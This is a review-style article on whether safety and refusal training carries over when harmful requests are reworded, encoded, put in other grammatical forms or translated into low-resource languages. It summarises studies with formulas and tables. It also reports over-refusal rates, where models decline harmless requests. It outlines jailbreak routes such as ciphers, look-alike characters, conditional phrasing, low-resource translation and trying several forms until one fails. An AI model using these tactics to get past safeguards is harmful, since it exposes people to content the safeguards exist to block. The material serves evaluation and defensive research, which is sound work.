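# Which surface features of inputs safety fine-tuning must explicitly cover

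## Refusal training and the form of a request

A large language model is a computer program that continues text, and its developers build it in two phases. In pretraining, they adjust the program's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its behavior, so that it predicts each next token (a word or a piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. The resulting model can write in many languages and formats, but it does not consistently decline any kind of request. In fine-tuning, the developers train the model further on a much smaller, selected set of examples to turn it into an assistant. Refusal training is the part of fine-tuning that teaches the model to decline harmful requests, such as those for help with fraud.

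Most of the harmful requests in refusal training are short, plain-text English requests that arrive in a single chat message. Users of the finished model write in many languages, paste in long documents, spread a request over several messages, send pictures, and connect the model to software that acts on its output. Developers need to know whether refusal learned from the first kind of request carries over to the others. Where it does not, they need to know whether some principle identifies in advance what the training must include, or whether they have to collect examples of everything.

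### How a model learns to refuse

The Allen Institute for AI is one of the few developers that publish their training data, so the proportion of safety examples can be calculated for its models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. For the 7-billion-parameter model that reasons before it answers, the first stage of fine-tuning used 2,268,468 examples, of which 89,642, about 4 percent, came from three safety collections. The next stage trained on pairs of better and worse answers, and 11,881 of its 200,000 prompts, about 6 percent, were safety prompts. These shares overstate the amount of harmful material, because one of the three collections, WildGuardMix, also contains many harmless prompts. *WildGuard* (2024), the paper that describes it, lists 9,491 prompts from earlier human-written sources, of which 6,000 are benign requests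 from a dataset about helpfulness.

Refusal training works by demonstration, by reward, or by both in turn. A demonstration pairs a request with the answer the model ought to give. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) defines the loss, the quantity that training makes small, as an average over the examples. For *N* examples it comes to

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{m_i}\log p_\theta\big(a_{i,k}\,\big|\,q_i,\ a_{i,1},\dots,a_{i,k-1}\big)$$

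Here *q* is the request in example *i*, *a* is the desired answer with its *m* tokens, and *p* is the probability that the model with parameters θ assigns to each token of that answer, given the request and the preceding tokens. Some examples pair ordinary requests with helpful answers, and the others pair harmful requests with refusals. The formula has no term for harm. Any finite set of examples fits many rules, so if the harmful requests also share a language or a typical length, the model could use that as a cue too. The same paper, citing a 2023 study by Bianchi and colleagues, notes that a mix with about 5 percent refusals is often enough for safe responses to about 95 percent of harmful prompts. Such a small share is enough only because the model extends its refusals to requests it never saw.

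In training by reward, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) describes a version in which a fixed rule checks whether the answer is harmful, and a coefficient between 0 and 1 sets the balance between learning from harmful requests and learning from harmless ones. OpenAI uses demonstrations to instill the behavior and then a reward stage to refine it, according to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025). For o3, an earlier reasoning model, the target was correct refusal. For GPT-5, the company changed the reward to the product of two scores between 0 and 1, one for the answer's safety and one for its helpfulness, so a plainly unsafe answer receives a reward of zero however helpful it is. GPT-5 still declines requests that it cannot safely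 meet even in part, but refusal is no longer the only aim of its safety training.

Both methods learn from whatever requests developers supply, and those requests cover a narrow range. *SafetyPrompts* (2024), a review of 144 open safety datasets published between June 2018 and December 2024, found a clear lack of non-English data. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reports on its Alignment Science Blog that nearly all of Claude 4's harmlessness training consisted of chat without tool calls, the structured commands a model uses to operate outside software.

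### Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

The best-known account of why refusal fails is *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023). *Jailbroken* tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, and proposed two failure modes. With *competing objectives*, a prompt sets the goals of training against one another, so that refusing would mean doing worse at continuing text plausibly or following instructions. *Mismatched generalization* can occur without this conflict, for example when a request changes form. Pretraining covers far more varied text than safety training does, so the model may understand a request that lies outside its safety data and answer it as if it had never been trained to refuse.

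Wei and colleagues also argued that larger models would not fix the problem. They sent 32 harmful requests both in plain English and in a standard computer encoding of text. GPT-4 gave a harmful answer to only one request (3 percent) in plain English, but to 34 percent when both the question and the answer were encoded. Its greater ability had made it vulnerable to the encoded requests. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo stayed at 3 percent only because it could not read the encoding, and 91 percent of its answers were not clearly either refusals or help.

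The argument is suggestive, though I would not call it — nor did its proponents — a proof.

When only the question was encoded, GPT-4's rate was 9 percent, or three requests, so much of the effect came from changing the answer's form. Wei and colleagues had no access to these models' training data and inferred that it lacked encoded requests. A more capable model might also learn to recognize harm in more forms, and the comparison doesn't rule that out for later models.

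### One request in several forms

A *surface feature* is a property of a request, such as its language, length or medium, that can change without changing what the person is asking for. A *form* is one value of a surface feature. The table shows one harmless request in four forms.

| Surface feature | Form | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Short English text | "How long should I boil an egg so the yolk stays soft?" |
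| Language | French | "Combien de temps faut-il cuire un œuf pour que le jaune reste coulant ?" |
| Number of turns | Three messages | A mention of an egg, then the wish for a soft yolk, then the question of how long to boil it |
| Medium | Photograph | A picture of the English question in handwriting |

A *matched comparison* puts the same request to the same model in two or more forms. *Transfer* occurs when a model that learned to refuse requests in one form also refuses them in another form that was absent from the training data. *Coverage* is the set of forms, and combinations of forms, that the training data include.

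*The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues, 2025) turns the idea into a formal condition and also reports its own matched comparisons. Let *M* be a one-to-one pairing between two sets of inputs, such as English requests and their Welsh translations. The pairing is *structural* if the two members *x* and *y* of every pair have the same core meaning and are equally harmful, 𝕀(*x*) = 𝕀(*y*), where 𝕀 sorts inputs into safe and unsafe. A model is *M-link safe* if a safe response to either member of a pair guarantees a safe response to the other. The condition requires only consistency, so a model that helped with every harmful request in both languages would meet it, as would a model that refused everything.

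It also rests on a judgment about meaning. Broomfield and colleagues acknowledge that no universal standard exists, so they accept either a clearly specified transformation that reasonably preserves meaning or a numerical measure of similarity between texts. In the egg example, *coulant* is closer to "runny" than to "soft", so a careful cook might give the French speaker a shorter time. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna, 2026) had two people check 120 Arabic prompts after conversion into other varieties and spellings. Of the 30 in Arabizi, which is Arabic in Latin letters, two were invalid or had changed their meaning, and six more were understandable but unnatural. Such faults could produce a gap of a few points between forms.

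A model can be right to answer one wording of a request and refuse another. A student who asks how forgers once passed off banknotes may want history, while someone who asks how to do it today wants instructions, so a test that recasts harmful requests in the past tense may also change what the user is asking for. Differences in apparent intent are harder to judge. Yuan and colleagues show that o3 fully answered one request for technical details about pyrotechnics but refused another that sought the same details in words more suggestive of harm. If the harm depends only on the information, at least one of those responses was wrong. But OpenAI's policy also tells the model to refuse when a user states a clear intent to do harm, even if the information would otherwise be allowed. Under that policy, the wording can be part of what the model has to judge, and two requests for the same facts are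 not necessarily equivalent.

### Harmful compliance and over-refusal

Two rates describe how a model responds to requests in a given form. The *harmful compliance rate*, which many papers call the attack success rate, is the share of harmful requests that get harmful help. The *over-refusal rate* is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses.

Neither is enough alone. For example, suppose a developer tests a model on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests in Welsh, before and after trying two training recipes.

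| Model | Harmful requests that get harmful help | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40 | 4 |
| After recipe A | 5 | 70 |
| After recipe B | 12 | 6 |

Recipe A leads to less harmful compliance than recipe B, but it does so mostly by teaching the model to refuse requests in Welsh. If one Welsh request in a hundred is harmful, then out of 10,000 requests, the model from recipe A gives harmful help 5 times and refuses 6,930 harmless requests. The model from recipe B gives harmful help 12 times and refuses 594 harmless requests.

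Real training can also produce over-refusal. When Zbib and colleagues trained five models on refusals alone, over-refusal passed 80 percent within 10 training steps for three of them and within 30 for the other two. When the training data also included helpful examples, selected versions refused about 90 to 93 percent of harmful prompts and 14 to 23 percent of harmless ones. In an older case, Claude v1.3 resisted every role-play prompt that Wei and colleagues tried, but it also refused a harmless control request in the same role-play form.

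*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured how often 21 open models refused harmless prompts and how often they gave unsafe answers to harmful ones. The correlation between the two rates was −0.03, although with so few models a moderate correlation in either direction remains possible. On one benchmark, DeepSeek-R1-7B refused 0.26 percent of harmless prompts and gave unsafe answers to 29.71 percent of harmful ones. Airavata-7B refused 40.70 percent of the harmless prompts and still gave unsafe answers to 11.70 percent of the harmful ones. Both rates were below 1 percent for Qwen-2.5-7B.

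### Who decides what counts as a refusal

Each study has to label the model's answers. Wei and colleagues labeled about 5,500 by hand. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* counts refusals by keyword, which takes little compute, but an English keyword list will miss a refusal in Welsh. Most large studies now use another language model, called the judge, to label the answers.

The choice of labels matters as much as the choice of judge, because an answer that is not a refusal may still be harmless. Among 44 answers to harmful prompts that human readers did not count as effective refusals, Zbib and colleagues found 25 that were harmful, nine that mixed refusal with some help, six that were confused and four that redirected the user to something safe. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) likewise found that models complied more often than they produced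 harmful text. In one small Llama model, harmfulness fell during fine-tuning while compliance rose. Broomfield and colleagues give a score of zero both to refusals and to failures to decode the request, so a low score on a request in an unfamiliar form may only mean that the model did not understand it.

*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) separates these cases with four labels: refusal, deflection, compliance and incoherent. Its two judges agreed on whether an answer complied in 98.7 percent of cases for one large group of models, and in 93.3 percent for a group whose answers were less fluent. Al Hasan and Biswas also used two judges, which ranked models almost identically on over-refusal (correlation 0.99) but much less similarly on harmful compliance (0.36). Scoring the same answers from Llama-3.1-8B, one judge put harmful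 compliance at 0.11 percent and the other at 1.12 percent.

Matched comparisons can mislead if the judge's own verdicts change with the form. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, translated the same answers from English into five languages and asked six judges to rate every version. On requests about violence and similar harms, each judge was consistent across languages about whether an answer was a refusal, scoring 0.86 to 0.99 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judges were less consistent about whether the answer was safe, scoring 0.37 to 0.80. Zbib and colleagues' judge matched human labels on 87.5 to 95 percent of answers in most varieties of Arabic but on 77.5 percent in Arabizi, the form where refusal changed most. By contrast, *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate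 LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) compared its judge with a human on 185 answers in English, Chinese and a mixture of the two, and found similarly close agreement in all three.

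## The same request reworded or encoded

The smallest change of form is rewording the same chat message. Zhou, Yao and colleagues, in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, tested how much wording affects refusal and whether a benchmark that uses only the standard wording accurately shows how a model behaves. They took 370 harmful requests from two public benchmarks, covering physical harm, cyber-abuse, fraud and violent wrongdoing, and gave each one to five models in five forms.

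### Five forms of 370 requests

Zhou and colleagues tested requests in five forms: the standard English wording, an English paraphrase, a Chinese translation, an English sentence with some phrases in Chinese, and an indirect or hypothetical question. They fixed every text in advance and sent the same text to every model. Some earlier tests had the target model do its own rewriting, but a model with refusal training may decline to rewrite a harmful request, or soften it, so the results mix rewriting skill with safety. Zhou and colleagues used Google Translate, which does not refuse, to produce the material for the paraphrases, the Chinese translations and the mixed sentences. Only the indirect questions came from a language model, DeepSeek-V3, which was also one of the models tested.

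The other four were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All five ran at temperature 0, so they picked the most probable next token instead of drawing one at random. Answers were limited to 256 tokens, which may have cut some off before they became harmful. The judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose developer had no model in the test. Its agreement with a human reader about harmful help, corrected for chance, was 0.86. GPT-4o, as a second judge, gave the same verdict as Claude on 95.2 percent of a sample of 250 answers. Most answers were plainly harmless, which inflates that figure somewhat, and the two judges' agreement corrected for chance was 0.67.

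No form was the worst for every model. For each of the four rewritten forms and each model, Zhou and colleagues counted the requests that changed from safe to unsafe and those that changed the other way, then tested whether the imbalance was larger than expected by chance. Only 6 of the 20 tests were significant after correction for multiple tests, and in five of those the rewriting lowered harmful compliance. In the sixth, GPT-4o-mini complied with more harmful requests when they were in Chinese. The tests could reliably detect only lopsided effects. Typically about 26 requests changed label, and with that number a test would miss a split of 78% to 22% about one time in five.

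Some of the protection may come from a change in meaning. The judge found that indirect questions kept the original intent in 82.4 percent of cases, compared with 92 to 94 percent for the other rewritten forms. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused indirect questions less often (61.6 percent, down from 71.4), but it also gave harmful help less often (7.3 percent, down from 14.9). Many of its answers were neither refusals nor harmful, as one would expect if the questions had become more abstract.

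### Failures that one wording misses

The averages hide a good deal of movement, because different requests fail in different forms. Let *S* with subscript *f* be the set of requests that get harmful help in form *f*. The share that get it in at least one of the five forms, the union, is

$$U = \frac{1}{370}\,\Big|\,S_1 \cup S_2 \cup S_3 \cup S_4 \cup S_5\,\Big|$$

The table gives harmful compliance as a percentage of all 370 requests.

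| Model | Standard wording | Worst single form | At least one form | Safe in standard wording, unsafe in another form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6 | 13.5 | 16.8 | 9.2 |
| GPT-4o | 5.4 | 7.0 | 12.4 | 7.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1 | 15.1 | 20.5 | 5.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9 | 14.9 | 27.8 | 13.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9 | 20.0 | 25.1 | 6.2 |

The union exceeded the worst single form by 3.3 to 12.9 percentage points. Zhou and colleagues note that the confidence intervals for this difference exclude zero in all five models, but this is a weak test because a union can never be smaller than one of its parts. The last column is a share of all requests, including those that had already failed in the standard wording. Of the requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro handled safely in that wording, about 15 percent failed in some other form.

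Zhou and colleagues used the same data to calculate how much of the union of failures from all five forms a tester would find with fewer forms. A tester using one form, chosen at random, would find 53 percent on average, compared with 73 percent for two forms, 85 percent for three and 93 percent for four. The figure for a single form ranged from 37 percent in Gemini 2.5 Pro to 68 percent in Gemini 2.5 Flash. These percentages are relative to the failures found with the five forms, so they don't measure how many a sixth would add. Three of the five forms also depend on the same translation system, which probably makes their failures overlap more than those of unrelated forms would.

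If a model's answers vary when the wording stays the same, it could produce new failures by chance, whatever the form of the request. To check, Zhou and colleagues sent the standard wording to GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 five times. DeepSeek's text differed in 98 percent of the repeats even at temperature 0, but none of the 370 requests went from a safe answer to an unsafe one in either model. Chance therefore explains little or none of the 9.2 and 6.2 percent in the table for those two models.

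The check left out Gemini 2.5 Pro, where the gap was largest. There is some reason to check it too, because Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, found much more variation in four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. At temperature 0, between 4.9 and 12 percent of 876 harmful requests changed label across five repeats. Larsen used three labels (refusal, partial help and full help), which allowed more changes, and the judge caused some of them. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable, and the set of 370 has no category for those. Both results could therefore be right, but the zero for two models may not hold for the other three.

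### A safety failure or general instability

Rewording can also make models refuse harmless requests, which suggests that it does more than hide harm. Zhou and colleagues put 250 harmless requests from XSTest through the same process. XSTest is a benchmark of safe questions that resemble unsafe ones, such as how to kill a computer process. Each of the GPT models went from answering to refusing 6 percent of these requests in at least one form. The rate was 10 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 14 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 18 percent for DeepSeek-V3. For Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, new refusals of harmless requests were more common than new cases of harmful help.

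This looks more like general instability than a one-way loss of safety. The comparison is rough, though, because the harmless requests cover different topics and were chosen to lie close to the line between acceptable and unacceptable, where a small shift in either direction changes the outcome.

Instability can still be a safety problem, depending on how often a person can ask. Averaged over the five forms, Gemini 2.5 Pro's harmful compliance was 10.2 percent, lower than in the standard wording. Someone who asks once, in whichever form comes to mind, therefore gains nothing from the variation, but trying all five forms gets harmful help with 27.8 percent of the requests.

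*Mood Matters* (Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on 100 harmful requests, each written in eight grammatical forms, including commands, questions and conditionals. Conditionals had the highest failure rate in every model, 15 to 71 percentage points above that of direct commands.

Part of that size comes from the way of counting. Klerings and colleagues drew ten answers to each request and counted a failure if any of the ten was harmful. If each answer has an independent probability *p* of being harmful, the probability of at least one failure is

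$$1-(1-p)^{10}$$

With ten tries, a rise in *p* from 2 to 10 percent becomes a rise from 18 to 65 percent. In Gemma-2 2B, a small Google model examined separately, the worst form added 60 points with ten tries but 24 points with a single answer made of the most probable tokens. Even 24 points is far more than the largest rise from any single form in the five models of Zhou and colleagues, which was 5.9 points. The two sets of models and forms overlap so little that it is hard to say which difference explains the gap.

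Gemma-2 2B refused all 100 harmful requests and 25 of 100 harmless ones when they were phrased as commands. When they were phrased in the conditional, it refused 76 harmful requests and 8 harmless ones. The gap between the two refusal rates shrank only from 75 to 68 percentage points, so the model could still distinguish harmful from harmless requests nearly as well. Grammatical form mainly changed how often the model refused overall, which was highest for commands and plain statements.

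Two other comparisons also suggest that refusals depend on wording. *When Style Breaks Safety* (2025) removed opening phrases such as "create a list of" from 2,134 harmful requests and found that nearly all of 36 models complied more often when the phrase was present. Removing the phrase also changes the request somewhat, because a model can answer a bare topic with a definition. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026) found that small changes in wording also affected refusals in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, and that the size of the effect depended on the kind of output requested.

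All of these results come from models that are no longer the newest. The five in the 370-request test date from 2024 and 2025. The results show that wording can matter a good deal, but the specific rates may not hold for later models.

### Encodings that a model cannot read

A reworded request is still ordinary text. Encodings and altered spellings add a further condition, because a model has to recover the request before it can help with it. Suppose a model understands a share *r* of the harmful requests in some encoding and gives harmful help with a share *c* of those it understands. Leaving aside harmful answers that it gives by accident, its harmful compliance rate is

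$$H = r \times c$$

If *c* is 40 percent, a model that can read 2 percent of the requests has a harmful compliance rate of 0.8 percent and looks very safe. If it could read 90 percent and its tendency to refuse stayed the same, the rate would be 36 percent. Wei and colleagues' comparison of GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 Turbo fits this pattern.

*Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (Maddula, 2026) measured misreading separately from refusal, using 300 harmful requests in seven forms and five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. In plain text, harmful compliance was 22.9 percent and misreading was 0.3 percent. Emoji and invisible characters left the text readable, and harmful compliance was still 20.3 and 17.2 percent, respectively. In a standard computer encoding, the models misread 65.6 percent of the requests (Mistral 7B answered one with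 a recipe for tomato sauce), and harmful compliance fell to 0.1 percent.

The five models gave harmful help in 343 cases when requests were in plain text. When the same requests were encoded, 299 of these cases became misreadings and only 34 became safe responses. Counting only harmful answers would have made this look like a large gain in safety. Mistral 7B produced most of the harmful help in the test, so the plain-text rate is weak evidence about the other four models. The judge also labeled answers as misreadings more readily than a human reader did, so the true share of misreadings may be somewhat lower.

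Refusals can be misleading in a similar way. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models on 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on the same themes, first in plain text and then with letters replaced by similar-looking characters. The encoded requests came inside a message explaining that they were encoded. The models could read most of the encoded text. The table shows the percentage of requests each model refused.

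| Model | Plain, harmful | Plain, harmless | Encoded, harmful | Encoded, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92 | 10 | 99 | 99 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92 | 11 | 91 | 30 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 95 | 16 | 93 | 48 |
| Mistral-7B | 38 | 1 | 91 | 63 |

The four models look almost equally safe when tested only on encoded harmful requests. But Llama refused every encoded request, including the harmless ones, while Qwen still distinguished harmful from harmless requests fairly well. The encoding was not always responsible, since Llama also refused 83 percent of the harmless requests when Zhang and colleagues put them in the same announcement as ordinary, unencoded text. Qwen refused 12 percent of these, about as many as without the announcement. Mistral refused all 200 requests in a second encoding because it could not read any of them.

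### What changes when the model can read

Models vary widely in their ability to read encoded text. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?*, asked five 2024 models to decode text and scored the results from 0 to 1 for similarity to the original. On one simple cipher, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.99 and GPT-4o 0.96, but GPT-4o-mini scored 0.66, Gemini 1.5 Pro 0.19 and Mistral Large 0.07. None of the five could read text under modern encryption. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, found that, on benchmark questions, stronger Claude models could read encodings that weaker ones could not, and lost less accuracy.

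Such scores measure what a model can read, but a model may treat harmful text differently. Across four simple ciphers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decoded 71 percent of harmless texts exactly, but 46 percent of harmful instructions. GPT-4o's figures were 48 and 42 percent. The two sets of texts were not matched for length or style, but Maskey and colleagues take the difference as a sign that refusal training also affects how models handle some encoded requests.

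A direct test of the capability argument would keep the harmful requests and the encoding the same and change only whether the model can read them. Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, came close to this by teaching models a simple invented encoding. At first, Llama3-8B scored zero on encoded questions in general knowledge, science and mathematics, and gave no harmful help with encoded requests. After fine-tuning on only harmless encoded examples, it scored 42, 73 and 64 percent on these questions, close to its scores in plain text. It then complied with 40.3 percent of harmful requests in the encoding, compared with 1.7 percent in plain text.

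Fine-tuning on encoded requests therefore opened a large gap, even though the training included no harmful examples. Because the requests were paired with helpful answers, the model may have learned to answer text in this form as well as to read it. A model that picks up an encoding during pretraining would not be trained to answer in this way, so its gap might be smaller.

Li and colleagues also tested two commercial models without fine-tuning them, by placing examples of the encoding in the prompt. Harmful compliance rose from 2.3 to 43 percent in Gemini 3 Flash and from 0 to 12 percent in Claude 4 Sonnet. Both models still scored well on encoded science and mathematics questions, so reading ability alone does not explain the difference between them. Their safety training, or the filters around them, must have carried over to the encoding to different degrees.

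A model can also give harmful help without reading the request accurately. In another set of runs, Li and colleagues included some harmful encoded examples in the training and then damaged the encoded test text. As they deleted more characters, benchmark scores and harmful compliance both fell to almost zero. When they inserted characters, scores fell to about zero, but harmful compliance remained at 36 percent. Perhaps the model needed only the gist of a harmful request but every digit of a mathematics problem. The product *r* × *c* is still a useful description, but a low benchmark score in an encoding does not prove that *r* is low for harmful requests.

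### Whether training on one rule reaches others

Adding encoded requests to refusal training works well only if refusal learned under one encoding rule carries over to others. Language games such as Pig Latin, in which speakers alter words by a fixed rule, are a convenient test because researchers can change the rule slightly and keep everything else the same. In *When Safety Alignment Fails to Generalize*, Long, Peng and colleagues (2026) varied such rules across open and closed models and found that safety training on one form failed to carry over even to minimal variations. The possible variations are endless, so if each needs its own training examples, developers cannot cover them all.

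Broader training seems to reach encoded text, at least in part. Zhang and colleagues studied Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of fine-tuning. Between the first and last stages, the difference between its refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests grew from 55 to 80 percentage points in plain text, and from 20 to 46 points in text written with look-alike characters. Most of the improvement came from fewer refusals of harmless requests. In encoded form, these refusals fell from 79 to 48 percent, while refusals of harmful requests fell only from 99 to 94 percent. The later stages helped both forms by nearly the same amount, so encoded text remained about as far behind plain text as before.

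## The same request in other languages

Translation changes nearly every word of a request but leaves what the person is asking for roughly the same. Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, translated harmful English requests into 12 languages. GPT-4, one of the best models at the time, gave harmful help with fewer than 1 percent of the requests in English but with 79 percent in low-resource languages, which have little text in a model's training data. The 79 percent counts every request that succeeded in at least one low-resource language, so it is a union like the one in the test of 370 reworded requests.

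Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern with English and nine other languages. ChatGPT and GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to less than 1 percent of requests in English. But ChatGPT answered 45 percent of requests unsafely in at least one language, and GPT-4 did so for 27 percent. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, found that GPT-4 gave harmful answers more often in low-resource languages, but also gave relevant answers less often, in about 80 percent of cases compared with almost 100 percent in high-resource languages.

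Later tests mostly find smaller gaps. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports on 75 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. None got an unsafe answer in English, while 35 of 375 (9.3 percent) did in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog combined. The paper compares this with the 79 percent from 2023 and finds the lower figure consistent with two more years of multilingual safety training. But the 79 percent counts requests that failed in at least one language, while the 9.3 percent counts each translation separately. Each of the five languages had between five and eight failures, so the 2023 measure would give between 11 and 47 percent here, depending on how many requests failed in more than one language. The two tests also used different models and requests.

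Other recent results are similar. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), in which people checked the answers, found that safeguards were slightly weaker in other languages than in English, and that the gap varied with the type of harm. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026) found that translating single messages into four African languages was ineffective as a jailbreak against five commercial assistants.

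A change of language can also make a model refuse harmless requests more often. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) tested two open models in English and 11 other languages. One refused 94 percent of a set of harmful requests in English but 74 percent in Turkish. The other refused harmful requests about equally often in every language, but it refused 6.4 percent of harmless requests in English and between 13.0 and 23.7 percent in the other languages.

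### Separating the request from the language

A model's failure rate in Swahili depends on how safe the model is, how hard the requests are, and the effect of Swahili itself. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tried to separate these with item response theory, statistical methods that testing organizations use to distinguish a student's ability from the difficulty of an exam question. They ran 16 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families at up to four randomness settings each, for a total of 61 configurations. Each configuration answered the 315 requests collected by Deng and colleagues ten times in each of ten languages, which produced about 1.9 million answers. GPT-5.2 judged the answers. On a sample of 300, it agreed with one human evaluator 93 percent of the time and with another 97 percent of the time.

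For request *i*, model *j* and language *L*, the probability of a safe answer is

$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma\Big(\alpha_i\big[(\theta_j+\delta_{jL})-(\beta_i+\gamma_L+\tau_{iL})\big]\Big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The function σ turns any number into a probability, which is one half when the model's robustness equals the request's difficulty. A request is "difficult" if models often fail to answer it safely.

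| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ | The model's overall robustness |
| δ | How much safer or less safe this model is in this language |
| β | The request's difficulty in English |
| γ | The difficulty that the language adds to every request |
| τ | The extra difficulty of this request in this language |
| α | How sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones |

In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero. Suppose, with invented numbers, that α is 1, θ is 2 and β is 0. The model then fails on 12 percent of its answers to the request in English. In another language with a γ of 0.5, the failure rate rises to 18 percent. If the request also has a τ of 1 in that language, perhaps because its key word is rare, the rate rises to 38 percent. A large γ suggests that the model needs safety training across the whole language, while a large τ suggests that it needs training on particular topics.

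The data alone cannot separate γ from τ, because raising γ by one and lowering every τ by one leaves the predictions unchanged. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose 40 requests that seemed to behave alike in all the languages and held their τ values close to zero. They also assumed that most other values of τ are small. The choice of the 40 is a weak point. In simulated data where half of the requests became harder in other languages and none became easier, 60 percent of the 40 were wrongly chosen, which is worse than choosing at random. With a mixture modeled on the real data, between 3 and 27 percent were wrongly chosen, but that mixture came from the same fit, so the better result is partly circular.

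With that caution, gaps specific to a request were most common in the languages with the least text. Even after the researchers allowed for each language's overall effect, 44 percent of the remaining 275 requests were harder in Javanese than in English, and 34 percent were harder in Swahili. The share was between 17 and 27 percent in each of the other seven languages. Gaps tended to be largest for requests about theft, property crime and weapons, and smaller for requests about discrimination. Answers in low-resource languages also varied more when the researchers repeated the same request, so a single answer per request is less reliable in those languages than in English.

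### Models that are weakest in English

The most surprising result is that English had the highest failure rate of all ten languages in 22 of the 61 configurations. Grok's 16 configurations gave unsafe answers to 22.0 percent of requests in English and 12.3 percent in Bengali. For the eight that did not reason before answering, the rates were 35.4 and 18.8 percent.

Settings of one model behave much alike, so the 22 configurations are not independent evidence. They are all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek ones and two of the five Claude ones. When Zhang and colleagues used only one setting for each of the 16 models, six did worst in English. They also repeated the test with a different set of requests and found the reversal in 22 of 53 configurations, but eight GPT configurations now showed it and eight Grok ones no longer did. Which models do worst in English therefore depends partly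 on the requests. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), which covers about 60 languages, most of the open models failed more often after translation, but Llama failed most often in English.

Zhang and colleagues checked whether Grok looked safer in Bengali only because it did not understand the requests. They found signs of incomprehension in 2.2 percent of Grok's answers. After they corrected for this, its failure rate was still 6 to 9 percentage points higher in English than in any low-resource language.

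Another reason for doubt is that GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 requests (14.3 percent) as harmless or mostly harmless, including one that asks how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card. A model that answers such a request in English but refuses it in Bengali might count as safer in Bengali when it is only less useful. This could explain some of the reversal, but it can hardly explain all of it in the configurations without reasoning, where the gap between English and Bengali is 16.6 points, larger than the share of doubtful requests.

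### Predicting a language left out of the fit

Developers could test fewer languages if they could predict how a model will behave in the untested ones. Zhang and colleagues left each language out in turn, fitted the statistical model to the other nine, and predicted which answers in the missing language would be safe. They scored these predictions by the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen safe answer gets a higher predicted chance of being safe than a randomly chosen unsafe one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1.

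The AUC was 0.875 when the researchers held out one language and 0.939 when they held out a random fifth of the data. Simple tables of past failure rates by language fell to chance on the held-out language, but they are a weak baseline for this test because they have no entries for that language.

The fit has no data on the missing language either, so it cannot estimate γ, δ or τ there and has to rely on the model's overall robustness and the request's difficulty in other languages. The high AUC therefore means that less robust models and harder requests tend to stay that way across languages. It is a poor guide to how often refusal will fail, because it depends only on the order of the predictions. If a new language made every request harder by about the same amount, the order would hardly change, and the AUC could stay high while the failure rate doubled. A developer could use such a fit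 to decide which requests to test first in Javanese, but would still have to test them.

A new family of models was harder to predict than a new language. The AUC for a new family was 0.834, lower than the 0.863 from a simple table of how often each request had failed in each language.

### Counting only requests answered safely in English

In *Global Security Blind Spots*, Migone (2026) tested ten widely deployed models in English and 78 low-resource languages, counting failures only on requests that a model had answered safely in English. The models' mean failure rates ranged from 21.9 to 44.4 percent.

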